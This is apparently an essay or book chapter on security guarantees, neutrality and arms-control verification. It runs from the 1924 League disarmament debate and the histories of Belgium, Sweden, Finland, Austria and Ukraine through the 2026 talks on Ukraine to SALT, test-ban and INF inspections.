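Finland, which had been independent for only six years and had a long border with Soviet Russia, wanted a stronger treaty. It thought the Council should identify an aggressor by majority vote, because that was a question of fact. If the Council could not agree on a response, Finland wanted a two-thirds vote to leave each member free to act, a rule that already applied to the neutralised Åland Islands. It also wanted the League to plan military and financial help before any war began.

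The Finns also noticed that each government had to announce its arms cuts before it could know what help it would receive, so it could not sensibly take that help into account. A great power could end the whole treaty by leaving it, which made the security on offer "very slender".

Belgium, which Germany had occupied for four years, also supported the scheme. It was the only one of the five to ask for inspection, which a commission of all the signatories would carry out in the same way in every country. If a state refused to supply information, others could treat the refusal as initial evidence that it had exceeded its limit. Belgium would not accept a rule that might make an army retreat behind a line drawn by the Council, because a country with so little room to retreat could lose its defensive position.

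The Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, which had stayed out of the First World War, all rejected the draft. The Dutch feared that allies would treat the agreed limits as minimums they could demand from one another, leaving a weak state no longer free to decide how small its army should be. Norway insisted that its own constitutional authorities must decide whether it fought. It also argued that League members had already promised to reduce their arms without any further guarantee.

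Sweden's reply contains the best argument of the five. It argued that the guarantee was worth almost nothing if members could refuse to send troops. But a binding duty to send them would make Sweden give up a right that its parliament had carefully preserved when the country joined the League. Partial membership without military duties would not solve this, because Sweden could then expect no military help in return. Sweden preferred to separate disarmament from the guarantee, and offered to reduce its forces if all the states that mattered to its security did so at the same time.

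The later history of these states and three others shows what happened to their forces under different promises. The figures below are approximate.

| State | Legal promise | Forces or spending | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, 1839–1914 | Five powers guarantee its neutrality | A field army of 117,000 in August 1914; a 1913 law aimed at a total of 340,000 | Growing fear of a German invasion |
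| Belgium, 1936–1940 | Britain and France promise help; Germany promises to respect its territory | Conscript service rises to 17 months; 600,000 men under arms by May 1940 | German troops enter the Rhineland |
| Sweden, 1925–1945 | None beyond the League Covenant | Deep cuts in 1925; annual spending rises from 118 to 148 million kronor under a 1936 plan, then about tenfold in the war | A calm decade, then German rearmament |
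| Finland, 1944–1990 | A 1948 treaty provides for Soviet help against Germany or its allies | From 500,000 troops in 1944 to a ceiling of 41,900 | Defeat and the 1947 peace treaty |
| Austria, from 1955 | Other powers recognise its neutrality but do not guarantee it | No army before 1955; then spending of little more than 1 percent of national income | The end of the Allied occupation |
| Ukraine, 1992–2022 | From 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promise to respect its borders | From 780,000 troops in 1992 to 130,000 in 2014 and just under 200,000 in early 2022 | Economic collapse, then the 2014 invasion |

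### Belgium and its guarantors

In 1839 Austria, Britain, France, Prussia and Russia recognised Belgium as a permanently neutral state and guaranteed that status. The treaty did not explain what each guarantor had to do if another one invaded. When France and Prussia went to war in 1870, the British prime minister, William Gladstone, made new treaties with both, promising that if either violated Belgian neutrality, Britain would join the other in defending it. Both stayed out of Belgium. Gladstone's treaties added the clear commitment that the 1839 guarantee lacked, but they expired a year after the war.

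The guarantee helped keep the Belgian army small. Many politicians thought that a country protected by five powers needed little more than a few fortresses. Until 1909, a man who drew a bad number in the conscription lottery could pay someone else to serve. Parliament adopted general conscription only in 1913, so Belgium had just a year to enlarge its army before the war began.

Neutrality also made that army harder to use. Any guarantor might become the enemy, so Belgium stationed divisions to face France and Britain as well as Germany. In 1906 a British military attaché and the Belgian chief of staff discussed how British troops might help if Germany invaded. The Germans found the papers in Brussels in 1914 and published them as proof that Belgium had already given up its neutrality. The charge was weak, since the talks concerned help after an invasion, but the risk of such a charge explains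 why a careful neutral would avoid the joint planning that makes a guarantee effective.

Germany demanded free passage through Belgium on 2 August 1914 and invaded two days later. Britain declared war the same day, and three of the original guarantors fought on Belgium's side, but Germany occupied nearly all of the country for the next four years. A guarantor may therefore keep its promise and still fail to protect the state it guaranteed. Britain also had strong reasons of its own to stop Germany from defeating France, so its decision to fight does not clearly show how much the 1839 treaty mattered.

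After the First World War, Belgium made a military agreement with France and joined the Locarno treaty. German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland in March 1936, and nobody expelled them. That October, King Leopold III called for an "exclusively and entirely Belgian" policy. In April 1937, Britain and France released Belgium from its Locarno duties but kept their own promise to defend it. Germany promised to respect Belgian territory that October.

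Belgium enlarged its forces as a result of this second period of neutrality. Socialists and many Flemish members of parliament had opposed longer conscription because they thought the army would end up serving French plans. Once the government had distanced itself from France, it could win their votes for longer service. But Belgium then avoided open staff talks with the British and French, who had to rush into the country in May 1940 without a properly coordinated plan. Although its army was far larger than in 1914, Belgium surrendered after eighteen days.

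### Sweden's early disarmament

Sweden cut its forces in 1925 without waiting for the simultaneous cuts it had proposed the year before. A new Social Democratic government passed a defence law that abolished many regiments and shortened training. Germany was nearly disarmed, and Soviet Russia was recovering from civil war. Sweden could disarm because these neighbours were weak. A promise of protection is a less convincing explanation, since the League's was as uncertain in 1925 as when Sweden had criticised it.

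Sweden could reduce its forces much faster than it could rebuild them. Parliament approved rearmament in 1936, but the country was still short of modern aircraft and tanks when Germany occupied Denmark and Norway in April 1940. The United States then stopped delivery of many of the planes Sweden had bought there. For three years Sweden let German soldiers cross its territory by train, and in 1941 it let a division pass through to Finland. It ended the regular traffic in 1943, when its forces were much stronger and Germany was losing the war.

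After 1945 Sweden maintained one of the largest air forces in Europe, but its independence still relied on NATO, which it had refused to join. Swedish planners assumed that NATO would occupy most Soviet forces and that Sweden would have to resist only the rest.

### Two nuclear programmes without an alliance

Sweden began studying nuclear weapons in 1945, and in 1954 its supreme commander publicly argued for acquiring them. The military mainly wanted small weapons to use against an invasion fleet and the ports it would need. Opponents, including the Social Democratic women's organisation, replied that the weapons would make Sweden a target and make it harder for the country to stay out of a nuclear war. Military support also weakened as officers realised how much conventional equipment they would have to give up for the programme.

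Sweden's governing party was divided, so around 1960 it adopted a policy of "freedom of action". Scientists could study how to protect the country against nuclear weapons, which taught them much of what they needed to build a bomb, but the government postponed a decision on production. This kept Sweden close to a bomb without the cost of making one. Sweden signed the NPT in 1968 and ended the remaining work over the next few years.

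Sweden may also have had more outside protection than its official policy implied. An American policy paper from 1960 recommended that the United States be ready to help Sweden against a Soviet attack, as part of a NATO or United Nations response. A Swedish commission reported in 1994 that the country's armed forces had secretly prepared to receive Western help. This evidence supports Debs and Monteiro's decision to classify Sweden as a state with a loose ally. But hardly any ordinary Swedes knew of these preparations, so the preparations cannot explain the popular opposition to the bomb.

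Switzerland had less reason to expect a direct attack, yet it kept the nuclear option open longer. In 1958 its government declared that the army should have nuclear weapons to defend the country's neutrality. Swiss voters rejected a ban in 1962, and in 1963 they rejected a proposal to require a referendum on any purchase. The programme still made little progress. A scandal over the cost of French Mirage fighters in 1964 damaged confidence in expensive weapons projects, and in 1969 an accident wrecked an experimental Swiss reactor. Switzerland signed the NPT that year, ratified it in 1977 and dissolved its last nuclear weapons committee in 1988.

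Both countries faced high costs, and the NPT gave them some assurance that other European states, above all West Germany, would also abstain. Neither yet had a weapon, which made the decision easier. These cases are therefore better evidence about states that are considering a bomb than about states that already have one.

### Finland and Austria beside stronger powers

Finland fought the Soviet Union twice between 1939 and 1944 and lost territory but avoided occupation. The 1947 peace treaty limited Finland's army to 34,400 men, its navy to 4,500 and its air force to 3,000, with no more than 60 combat aircraft. It also prohibited bombers, submarines, guided missiles and nuclear weapons. In a 1948 treaty with Moscow, Finland promised to resist if Germany or an ally of Germany attacked it, or attacked the Soviet Union through Finnish territory. The Soviet Union would help if necessary, on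 terms the two governments would agree on.

The 1948 Finno-Soviet treaty gave Finland a security guarantee from the country it feared most. In 1961 the Soviet government proposed military consultations under the treaty, citing the danger from West Germany. President Urho Kekkonen persuaded Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, to postpone them. Finland stayed independent partly by avoiding the military help the treaty promised, and it also limited its criticism of Soviet policy.

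The limits were less severe than they look. The troop limit applied only to men in service at any one time, so Finland trained its young men for a few months, released them into the reserve and called up the next group. By the 1980s it could mobilise several hundred thousand soldiers. In the early 1960s Britain and the Soviet Union also accepted that the missile ban did not cover defensive missiles. In 1990 Finland declared that the military restrictions, except the ban on nuclear weapons, no longer applied.

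Austria accepted neutrality in return for the departure of the Soviet, American, British and French armies that had occupied it since 1945. The State Treaty of May 1955 banned nuclear weapons, guided missiles and some other arms, but set no limit on the number of troops. In October, after the occupation had ended, parliament passed a law committing Austria to permanent neutrality and to defending that neutrality "with all means at its disposal". The law also barred Austria from joining military alliances or allowing foreign bases.

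In preparatory talks with Moscow, the Austrians had said they would welcome a four-power guarantee of their territory, but the four powers never gave one. Without one, Austria in principle had as much reason as Sweden to build a strong army. It spent far less, partly because it had to start from nothing and partly because many Austrians thought a Soviet attack on them would lead to a wider war. The missile ban also left its air defences weak until Austria declared the ban obsolete in 1990.

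### Does a neutral state need more weapons or fewer?

Supporters of neutrality argue that a state which threatens nobody, hosts no foreign bases and takes no side gives others little reason to attack it. Critics reply that such a state must defend itself without the help of allies. The Hague Convention of 1907 adds to this burden by forbidding a neutral state to let warring armies cross its territory. If it cannot keep one side out, the other side has a reason to enter first.

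Both arguments can be right, as an invented example shows. Suppose that seizing a small state would be worth 30 to a neighbour, and that 10 of this comes from keeping a rival's troops out. If the state joins the rival's alliance, there is a 50 percent chance that the rival will defend it and inflict losses of 40 on the neighbour. The neighbour therefore expects to lose 20 to the rival, so the state's own forces must be able to inflict losses of just over 10 to deter an attack. If the state is believably neutral instead, the neighbour no longer gains 10 by excluding its rival, but the state also loses the rival's help. Seizing it would then be worth 20, so its own forces would have to be able to inflict losses of just over 20.

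In this example the alliance allows a smaller army than neutrality if the chance of help is above 25 percent, and requires a larger one if it is below. If the attacker thinks there is a 20 percent chance that outsiders will rescue the neutral state even without a written commitment, the losses its own army must inflict fall from 20 to 12. Sweden was hoping for roughly this during the Cold War.

Neutrality did not have a single effect on actual defence spending either. Around 1960 Sweden spent roughly 4 percent of national income on defence and Switzerland about 2.5 percent, while Finland spent less than 2 percent and Austria little more than 1 percent. Norway and Denmark, which were in NATO, spent around 3 percent. Sweden's position between the blocs gave it more to defend than Austria had, and its wealth and arms industry made a large force easier to afford. Finland had a treaty limit on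 its forces and a strong neighbour to avoid provoking. Comparing neutrals with allies as groups would hide these differences.

### Why Finland and Sweden joined NATO

Finland and Sweden applied together to join NATO in May 2022, three months after Russia invaded Ukraine. Finland joined in April 2023. Sweden had to wait until March 2024 because Turkey and Hungary delayed its approval.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine is the obvious cause of Finland's and Sweden's decisions to join NATO. Ukraine received weapons and money, but no outside power sent an army to fight for it. Finns and Swedes could see that NATO's partners did not get the protection its members had. Russia had also made nuclear threats, which even the best conventional army could not counter without an ally's extended deterrence.

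Some scholars and politicians emphasise that Finland and Sweden moved away from neutrality gradually. Both countries joined the European Union in 1995, trained with NATO and bought compatible equipment, so by 2022 they were militarily non-aligned but hardly neutral. This explains why NATO could absorb them quickly, but not why they sought membership when they did. Both governments had stayed out of the alliance throughout those years, and Finnish support for membership rose from around a quarter to around three quarters within months of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

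In December 2021, before the war, Russia demanded that NATO stop admitting new members. This also mattered, because Finnish leaders had long valued the option to apply as a substitute for membership, and Russia was now trying to remove it. The demand served Russia poorly, because a state that is no longer confident it will have the right to seek protection later has a reason to seek it at once.

Military weakness might explain Sweden's decision to join NATO, but not Finland's. Sweden had cut its defence spending from about 2.5 percent of national income at the end of the Cold War to about 1 percent, and had suspended conscription for several years. Finland had kept conscription, a large reserve and strong artillery, yet it led the move into NATO. Both countries have since raised their spending, treating the guarantee as an addition to national forces and not a reason to reduce them. Austria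 and Switzerland, which do not border Russia, have stayed out of NATO.

Finland's NATO membership has not ended Russian objections. In November 2026 the German newspaper Bild reported that Russian negotiators wanted Finland to return to its earlier status, according to Yeni Şafak's *Russia demands Finland leave NATO in Abu Dhabi talks*. The Kremlin's spokesman denied that they had demanded that Finland leave, as Averre (2026) notes in *Putin's Ukraine peace plan*.

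### The Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory, along with thousands of smaller ones that it sent to Russia by May 1992. The strategic warheads armed 176 long-range missiles and several dozen bombers. Ukraine agreed to give them up in return for fuel for its power reactors, financial help and written promises about its security.

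Russia, the United States and Britain signed those promises in Budapest on 5 December 1994. They promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, to refrain from force and economic coercion, and not to use nuclear weapons against it. If someone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, they would seek help for it from the UN Security Council, where each had a veto. They also agreed to consult if questions arose about these commitments, but did not promise to fight for Ukraine.

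American officials chose the English word "assurances" because they used "guarantees" for commitments to allies. The Ukrainian and Russian texts used words that normally mean "guarantees". The ambiguity let Ukrainian politicians present the document at home as a stronger commitment than Washington had agreed to. Russia's promise was a negative security assurance, so it gave Ukraine no protection if Russia broke it.

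Russia seized Crimea in February and March 2014, then backed a war in eastern Ukraine with weapons and troops. Ukrainian law at the time committed the country to staying outside military alliances, so Russia did not need force to keep it out of NATO. This legal neutrality did not satisfy Russian leaders, who had other complaints, including the fall of Ukraine's pro-Russian president and its planned agreement with the European Union. Ukraine asked for consultations under the Budapest Memorandum, but Russia did not attend. Russian officials later claimed that the memorandum's only real obligation was not to use nuclear weapons, which ignores the commitment in its first paragraph to respect Ukraine's sovereignty and borders.

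Ukraine's military weakness also had domestic causes. The memorandum required no cuts to conventional forces, but Ukrainian governments let the army shrink because they lacked money, tolerated corruption and did not expect a war with Russia. In March 2014 the acting defence minister reported that only about 6,000 ground troops were ready for combat. An army that had prepared for invasion might have made the seizure of Crimea much harder, regardless of what the three powers had signed.

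Ukraine abandoned its non-aligned status in December 2014 and rebuilt its army, but it had no binding promise of help when Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022. The United States and Britain then supplied weapons and intelligence on a very large scale, well beyond anything they had promised in Budapest, but this help came too late to deter the invasion.

### Could Ukraine have used the warheads?

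Ukraine could not simply have launched the missiles in 1994. The Russian general staff held the codes, and the missiles were designed for targets much farther away than most of those Ukraine would have wanted to threaten. Ukraine had physical custody of the weapons and tried to develop a way to block a launch, but that is much easier than ordering one.

Those who think Ukraine gave up a real deterrent point to its industry. Ukraine had built some of the Soviet Union's largest missiles and their guidance systems, and it had capable physicists and uranium mines. Its engineers might have replaced the warheads' locks or used the nuclear material in new bombs for aircraft. Some estimated that they needed only a year or 18 months to gain working control. Others were less optimistic because Ukraine had no warhead factory, no plant for making the nuclear material and no test site, and it depended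 on Russia for maintenance.

Ukraine's harder problem was surviving until the weapons worked. Its economy was collapsing, and prices rose roughly a hundredfold in 1993. The United States and Europe would probably have withheld aid and refused to treat Ukraine as a normal partner, and Russia would have had a reason to strike before Ukraine finished. By Debs and Monteiro's argument, a state in this position needs a protector until its weapons work, and Ukraine had none.

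John Mearsheimer, an American political scientist, argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep nuclear weapons because Russia might one day attack it and no one else would defend it. Russia did later attack, but this does not establish that Ukraine could have kept the weapons or that they would have prevented the seizure of Crimea. Russian soldiers without insignia took control there almost without a fight, and a threat of nuclear war over such a limited operation might not have been believable.

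Ukraine arguably gave up the material for a possible deterrent, not a working deterrent. It still had bargaining power, since Washington and Moscow badly wanted the warheads removed. The strongest criticism of the 1994 deal is that Ukraine had little power to demand a better promise after the last warhead left in 1996.

### Guarantees for Ukraine in late 2026

In November 2026 American envoys proposed a guarantee for Ukraine modeled on NATO's Article 5. Jared Kushner, President Trump's son-in-law, discussed it with Ukrainian and European officials in Berlin on 19 November, after talks with Russia in Abu Dhabi and Moscow. But the Americans had privately ruled out putting troops or bases in Ukraine, according to the Kyiv Independent's *US rules out troops, military bases in Ukraine under post-war security guarantees* (2026). An "Article 5-like" promise also leaves open which countries would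 respond to an attack and whether they would have to use force.

President Volodymyr Zelensky wants a written security guarantee that lasts for decades, well beyond Trump's presidency. Meduza's *Zelensky questions whether Kyiv and Washington mean the same thing* (2026) reports that he also wants foreign troops in Ukraine after the war. The Kyiv Independent found that the United States would prefer to settle the guarantee in the final peace agreement. Finland's objection of 1924 applies here, because Ukraine would have to negotiate over territory and the size of its army before it knew what help it could expect.

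Kushner said any guarantee would go to Congress and should be unlikely ever to be used, as Zoria (2026) reports in *Washington now says it would consider a NATO-style guarantee for Ukraine*. Congressional approval would make the promise harder for a later president to ignore than the Budapest Memorandum. But if Ukraine made its concessions before the vote, it would take the risk that France took in 1919. The condition that the guarantee be unlikely to be used is reasonable if the guarantee is strong enough to deter Russia, but if the condition only means that Washington wants little risk of having to fight, Russia may notice that reluctance.

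A weak guarantee could also damage existing alliances. Six NATO diplomats feared that a poor response to a new attack on Ukraine would undermine confidence in Article 5, according to UA.News' *NATO allies fear Article 5 impact from US guarantees for Ukraine*. Ukraine's ambassador to NATO, Alona Hetmanchuk, wants a binding treaty with an integrated command, joint plans, regular exercises, and equipment and forces placed in Ukraine in advance. These are largely the preparations that Belgium avoided in the 1930s and Britain never made with France under Locarno.

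European governments could provide some of them. A coalition of 35 countries led by France and Britain has planned a force for Ukraine after a ceasefire, and 2,800 soldiers practised a rapid deployment in Poland in November, according to Deschide.md's *Promisiunea vagă a SUA privind securitatea Ucrainei stârnește îngrijorările aliaților europeni*. The coalition has not yet decided which countries would contribute troops or how they would respond if Russia broke the ceasefire. Its members also want a real ceasefire before they deploy, so Russia could keep them out by continuing to fight.

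Russia's position on the guarantee is disputed. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia accepts Article 5-style security guarantees for Ukraine, Kushner claims* (2026) reports Kushner as saying that Moscow was "comfortable" with the idea. But Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, rejected any formula for quasi-membership of NATO, and Vladimir Putin told the envoys that European troops in Ukraine would be a legitimate target. Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, had said on 9 November that any guarantee must be acceptable to Russia. That condition resembles the unanimity rule in the League's draft, except that it would give the likely aggressor a say over the guarantee in advance. In the failed talks of 2022, Russia had similarly wanted every guarantor, itself included, to agree before any came to Ukraine's defence.

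The two sides are even further apart on the size of Ukraine's army. In Istanbul in 2022, Russia reportedly asked for a limit of 85,000 troops and Ukraine offered 250,000 (DeCamp, *Ukraine Wants Western Funding for 800,000-Strong Military for 10 Years After War*, 2026). An American draft of November 2025 set the limit at 600,000, and a revision a month later raised it to 800,000. According to a senior Ukrainian source, Ukraine now wants at least ten years of outside funding for an army of that size (UNN, *Ukraine seeks 10 years of support for an 800,000-strong army*, 2026).

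A limit of 800,000 would therefore restrict Ukraine very little, and money might constrain it more than the treaty. But Russia still wants real restrictions, and a document it prepared for the Abu Dhabi talks would limit Ukraine's forces, stop Western arms deliveries, and ban foreign troops and military facilities from the country, according to Fakti.bg's *Russia Calls for a New Security Architecture in Europe*. Bild's account adds that Ukraine would have to demilitarise the ports of Odesa and Mykolaiv. In return, Russia would remove its nuclear weapons from Belarus and drop plans to station intermediate-range missiles there, but neither step would reduce the army that has invaded Ukraine.

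Finland's experience suggests that the number of troops in service may matter less than the other terms. Ukraine has hundreds of thousands of veterans, so it could have a large reserve even under a low troop limit if it could keep training and equipping them. A ban on Western weapons would make that reserve much less useful, and a ban on foreign troops would remove the most visible sign that other countries would fight for Ukraine. All three terms together would leave Ukraine with a promise much like the one it received in 1994, a smaller army than it has now, and an enemy that has already broken such a promise. Some of Russia's terms may be an opening bid. UNN's *The Kremlin is using the American peace initiative* (2026) cites the analyst Mark Galeotti, who thinks Moscow is deliberately asking for too much to win concessions.

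NATO membership would settle many questions about the guarantee. Zelensky says the Americans have asked whether Ukraine would withdraw from the rest of the Donbas if it could join, though the White House has not confirmed such an offer. The territory includes a fortified line that Ukraine has held for years. Ukraine could not easily recover those defences if the promised membership never came, a risk similar to the one Belgium worried about in 1924, when it feared retreating to a line chosen by others. Zelensky refuses to give up territory voluntarily but has suggested that a full offer of this kind could go to a public vote. Ryabkov has said that Russia will not accept Ukrainian membership.

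The talks became somewhat more specific at the end of the month. NATO's top commander, the American general Alexus Grynkewich, visited Kyiv on 30 November. Zelensky wrote in a post afterwards that the American and European sides had jointly confirmed specific options for the guarantees (Enikos.gr, *Ζελένσκι*, 2026). He expected negotiators to finish the details over the following days and weeks, before he took them to Trump and Congress. The United States was reportedly pressing for a peace agreement by January 2027 (UNN, *The Trump administration wants Ukraine and Russia to reach a peace agreement*, 2026). At the start of December, Ukraine still had no signed guarantee and had not agreed with Russia on any limit to its forces.

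## Inspections that rivals have accepted

Ukraine is looking for outside powers that could hold Russia to a settlement, but no third state was strong enough to enforce a bargain between the United States and the Soviet Union. Any limit on their nuclear forces therefore depended on what each could find out about the other. A 1951 CIA study, quoted by Coe and Vaynman, had already described the transparency–security trade-off that inspections would involve. Over the next four decades, the two governments tried degrees of access ranging from satellite photographs to inspectors who lived beside each other's missile factories.

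### Counting silos from orbit

SALT I relied for verification entirely on national technical means, which are the satellites, sensors and other intelligence that a state uses without the other side's help. Its interim agreement of 1972 froze the number of silos for long-range missiles and limited missile-carrying submarines. A silo takes months to build and cannot move, so a satellite will eventually photograph it. The agreement still required some cooperation, as each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide its launchers from them.

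In 1964 the United States had proposed a similar freeze on missiles, bombers and missile defences, with extensive on-site inspections to check compliance. The Soviet Union refused the inspections. Coe and Vaynman show from internal records that American officials did not want them either. Inspecting re-entry vehicles, which carry a missile's warheads back through the atmosphere, might have revealed how American warheads and decoys worked. But without such inspections, the officials saw no way to tell whether the Soviet Union was complying.

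Coe and Vaynman conclude that better satellites made the difference by 1972. Vaynman and Volpe point out that the United States was already photographing Soviet launch sites in the early 1960s, and that its analysts wrote in 1962 that they had identified the main facilities of the Soviet space programme. But the analysts had trouble telling the space and missile programmes apart because both used the same boosters and sites. By the early 1970s they could do so easily, because the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in hardened silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and still used well-known launch centres. Vaynman and Volpe say this change had little to do with better satellites.

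Both explanations are plausible, since silos are easy to find and are not used to launch space stations. But the military balance had also changed. In 1964 the United States had roughly four times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union, and a freeze would have preserved that lead. By 1972 the Soviet Union had more launchers, so the comparison cannot show that monitoring alone made SALT I possible. It is better evidence about the American side, whose officials rejected the inspections that their own proposal included.

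Counting launchers also did not show how many warheads they carried, because a satellite could photograph the lid of a silo but not what was under it. SALT I left warheads unlimited, and both countries went on fitting several to each missile.

### Three inspections or seven

A test ban was harder to monitor from a distance. Aircraft can collect radioactive debris far from an explosion in the atmosphere, and other countries can also detect explosions in space or under water. But a small underground test shakes the ground much as a small earthquake does, and the seismometers of the early 1960s often could not distinguish them. The United States and Britain wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors to look for drilling equipment and radioactive gas.

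In 1962–63 the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about how many of these visits each side could demand in a year. The United States had once asked for about twenty. In December 1962 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered two or three, apparently believing that an American negotiator had hinted this would be enough. The Americans denied giving any such hint and lowered their demand to seven.

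Suppose, as an invented example, that 70 tremors a year look suspicious, that five of them are secret tests, and that inspectors choose their sites at random. Seven visits give them a 42 percent chance of reaching at least one test, and three visits give them 20 percent. If better seismometers reduce the number of suspicious tremors to 20, three visits give them a 60 percent chance. Real inspectors would choose the most suspicious sites, and might still find nothing there. But the example suggests that better instruments could have improved the chance of detection more than four extra visits. The negotiators discussed unmanned seismic stations on Soviet territory but did not agree on how many there should be.

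The Soviet government called compulsory inspections espionage. American analysts who studied its position in 1963 thought it mainly feared that inspectors might learn where to aim an attack on Soviet missiles. In 1959 the Soviet government had accepted inspections in Antarctica, where it had no such secrets to protect. Domestic politics made compromise harder on both sides. President Kennedy doubted that the Senate would approve a test ban with fewer than seven inspections, and Khrushchev complained that he had struggled to persuade his colleagues to offer three.

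Khrushchev withdrew the offer in 1963. That August the three governments signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests because the governments could not agree on how to verify a ban on them. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out most of their nuclear tests underground after signing the treaty. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did much less to slow weapons development.

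### The gate at the missile factory

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The ban covered the Soviet SS-20, which could hit targets across Europe, and the American Pershing II, which Soviet leaders feared could reach Moscow within minutes.

Satellites were not enough to monitor this ban. The missiles were smaller than those in silos, and crews could move their launchers at night and hide them. An analyst comparing two photographs might count one launcher twice or miss it. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States therefore proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections, with almost unlimited access to any site connected with missiles, but the Soviet Union refused.

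Soviet leaders changed their minds about inspections after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the chief of the general staff, Marshal Akhromeyev, objected that inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganised some Soviet divisions were. His political colleagues outvoted him. They had begun to suspect that the armed forces were hiding incompetence more than military secrets. By 1987 the Soviet negotiator, Yuli Vorontsov, was offering to let inspectors inside missile factories, although the Americans had asked only to place them at the gates.

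Once the Soviet Union accepted the original American proposal, it became dangerous to the United States, which would have had to admit Soviet inspectors on the same terms. Those inspectors might have learned about stealth technology, advanced radar and manufacturing methods. The CIA recommended no on-site inspections at all. Critics nicknamed the plan "Fruit Loops" because it could have entitled Soviet inspectors to visit a breakfast-cereal factory. Coe and Vaynman also found that the United States had sometimes proposed inspections it could not have accepted itself, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse them and take the blame.

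The final treaty limited access. Inspectors counted the missiles at declared sites, watched their destruction, confirmed that bases had closed and could return at short notice. Each side could also keep a permanent team outside one factory in the other's country. The American team went to Votkinsk, where the Soviet Union had built the SS-20 and was still building the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed.

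The SS-20 and SS-25 missiles looked much alike, and both left the factory inside long canisters. Opening every canister would have shown the Americans far more about the SS-25 than the Soviet Union would accept. But the missiles' second stages differed in size, so American engineers built an X-ray scanner that measured this part through the canister wall. The scanner could show that a missile was not an SS-20 while revealing very little else. Soviet officials later complained that the images were several centimetres larger than the agreement allowed.

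The complete ban also made each piece of evidence easier to interpret. Under an earlier plan, each side would have kept 100 of these warheads, so inspectors would have had to decide whether a missile they found was one of the permitted ones. Under the ban, a single sighting proved a violation, although a ban needs closer monitoring than a limit of 100.

American officials knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some missiles. But Soviet forces could not test them or train with them without risking discovery, and untested missiles become less reliable. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet.

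### Which technologies suit inspection

The scanner worked because measuring one part was enough to tell a banned missile from a legal one. More generally, Vaynman and Volpe identify two properties of a technology that make such distinctions possible.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on the technology's physical appearance, how far military and civilian development follow the same path, how each side deploys the technology, and how quickly someone could convert it. When distinguishability is low, a state needs closer monitoring to detect cheating.

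Integration is how widely armed forces and civilian industry use the technology, which depends partly on its price. High integration makes inspection more dangerous to the inspected state because inspectors will learn about many things besides the weapon they came to check.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles since about 1970 | Warships, aircraft |
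| Military use hard to distinguish | Nuclear material, chemical weapons | Biotechnology since 1953, satellites since 1970, drones, cyber weapons |

Long-range missiles are the easiest case. Nuclear material is harder, because a plant that enriches uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb. But nuclear plants are expensive and isolated, and inspecting them reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. States could therefore accept regular visits from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that checks civilian nuclear programmes under the NPT. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use these inspectors for industrial espionage, but did not say that inspections would endanger their other defences. They also thought inspectors could assure the Soviet Union that West Germany was not building a bomb, giving the Soviets less reason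 to attack.

Biotechnology has the worst combination of traits for arms control. Dangerous organisms are microscopic, some have peaceful uses, and the equipment for growing them is common in medicine and industry. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone". The only significant agreement they find there is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspections.

As satellites developed, their peaceful and military uses became harder to tell apart. In the 1960s each type had a narrow purpose, and the United States was confident that it could detect Soviet bombs in orbit. A decade later, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also disable it. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. The Soviet Union wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems. The United States insisted the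 Shuttle was civilian but could not find a safe way to prove it.

Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies in 29 episodes, covering every type of modern weapon and not just famous treaties. This breadth is a strength, but they had to judge both properties and why talks failed. Sixteen episodes fall in the category that contains warships and aircraft, and only five in the dead zone. They also left out components such as microprocessors because states had little reason to limit them, and these would mostly have fallen in the dead zone. Their evidence shows that technology can make an agreement much harder, but not how often it makes one impossible.

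*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scored 31 signed agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as the number of checks, how deeply inspectors could look, and whether a state could refuse them. START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, scored 59, its successor New START 57 and the INF Treaty 54, compared with 19 for the Biological Weapons Convention. Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were large exceptions, which the researchers think political conditions explain better than the danger of the weapons does.

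The scores depend on weights that the researchers chose. They gave the Antarctic Treaty only 17, although it lets inspectors enter any station at any time. That access exposed few of its members' secrets, so a high score may reflect how difficult a treaty was to negotiate as much as how well its members can detect cheating.

### How political change opens the way

When technology and weapons stay the same, politics may explain why enemies reach an agreement in one year and not another. In her 2026 book, Vaynman argues that domestic political volatility, such as a new leader, a change of cabinet or public unrest, creates the uncertainty that makes agreements more likely.

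Volatility can lead to an agreement in two ways. States that expect each other to show restraint may rely on an informal understanding, but when they become less certain, they hedge with a written agreement that has light monitoring, such as an exchange of reports. States that expect each other to cheat start with no agreement, but volatility can make them willing to risk one with intrusive inspection.

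An example with invented numbers shows how both routes can follow from the same reasoning. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to a state and continued competition is worth 0. Light monitoring reduces the state's payoff by 2, and heavy monitoring reduces it by 5 because it exposes more secrets. If the rival cheats, the state loses 30 with no monitoring, 12 with light monitoring and 3 with heavy monitoring.

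| Chance that the rival will comply | Informal understanding | Light monitoring | Heavy monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8 | 7 | 4.6 |
| 80% | 2 | 4 | 3.4 |
| 50% | −10 | −2 | 1 |
| 20% | −22 | −8 | −1.4 |

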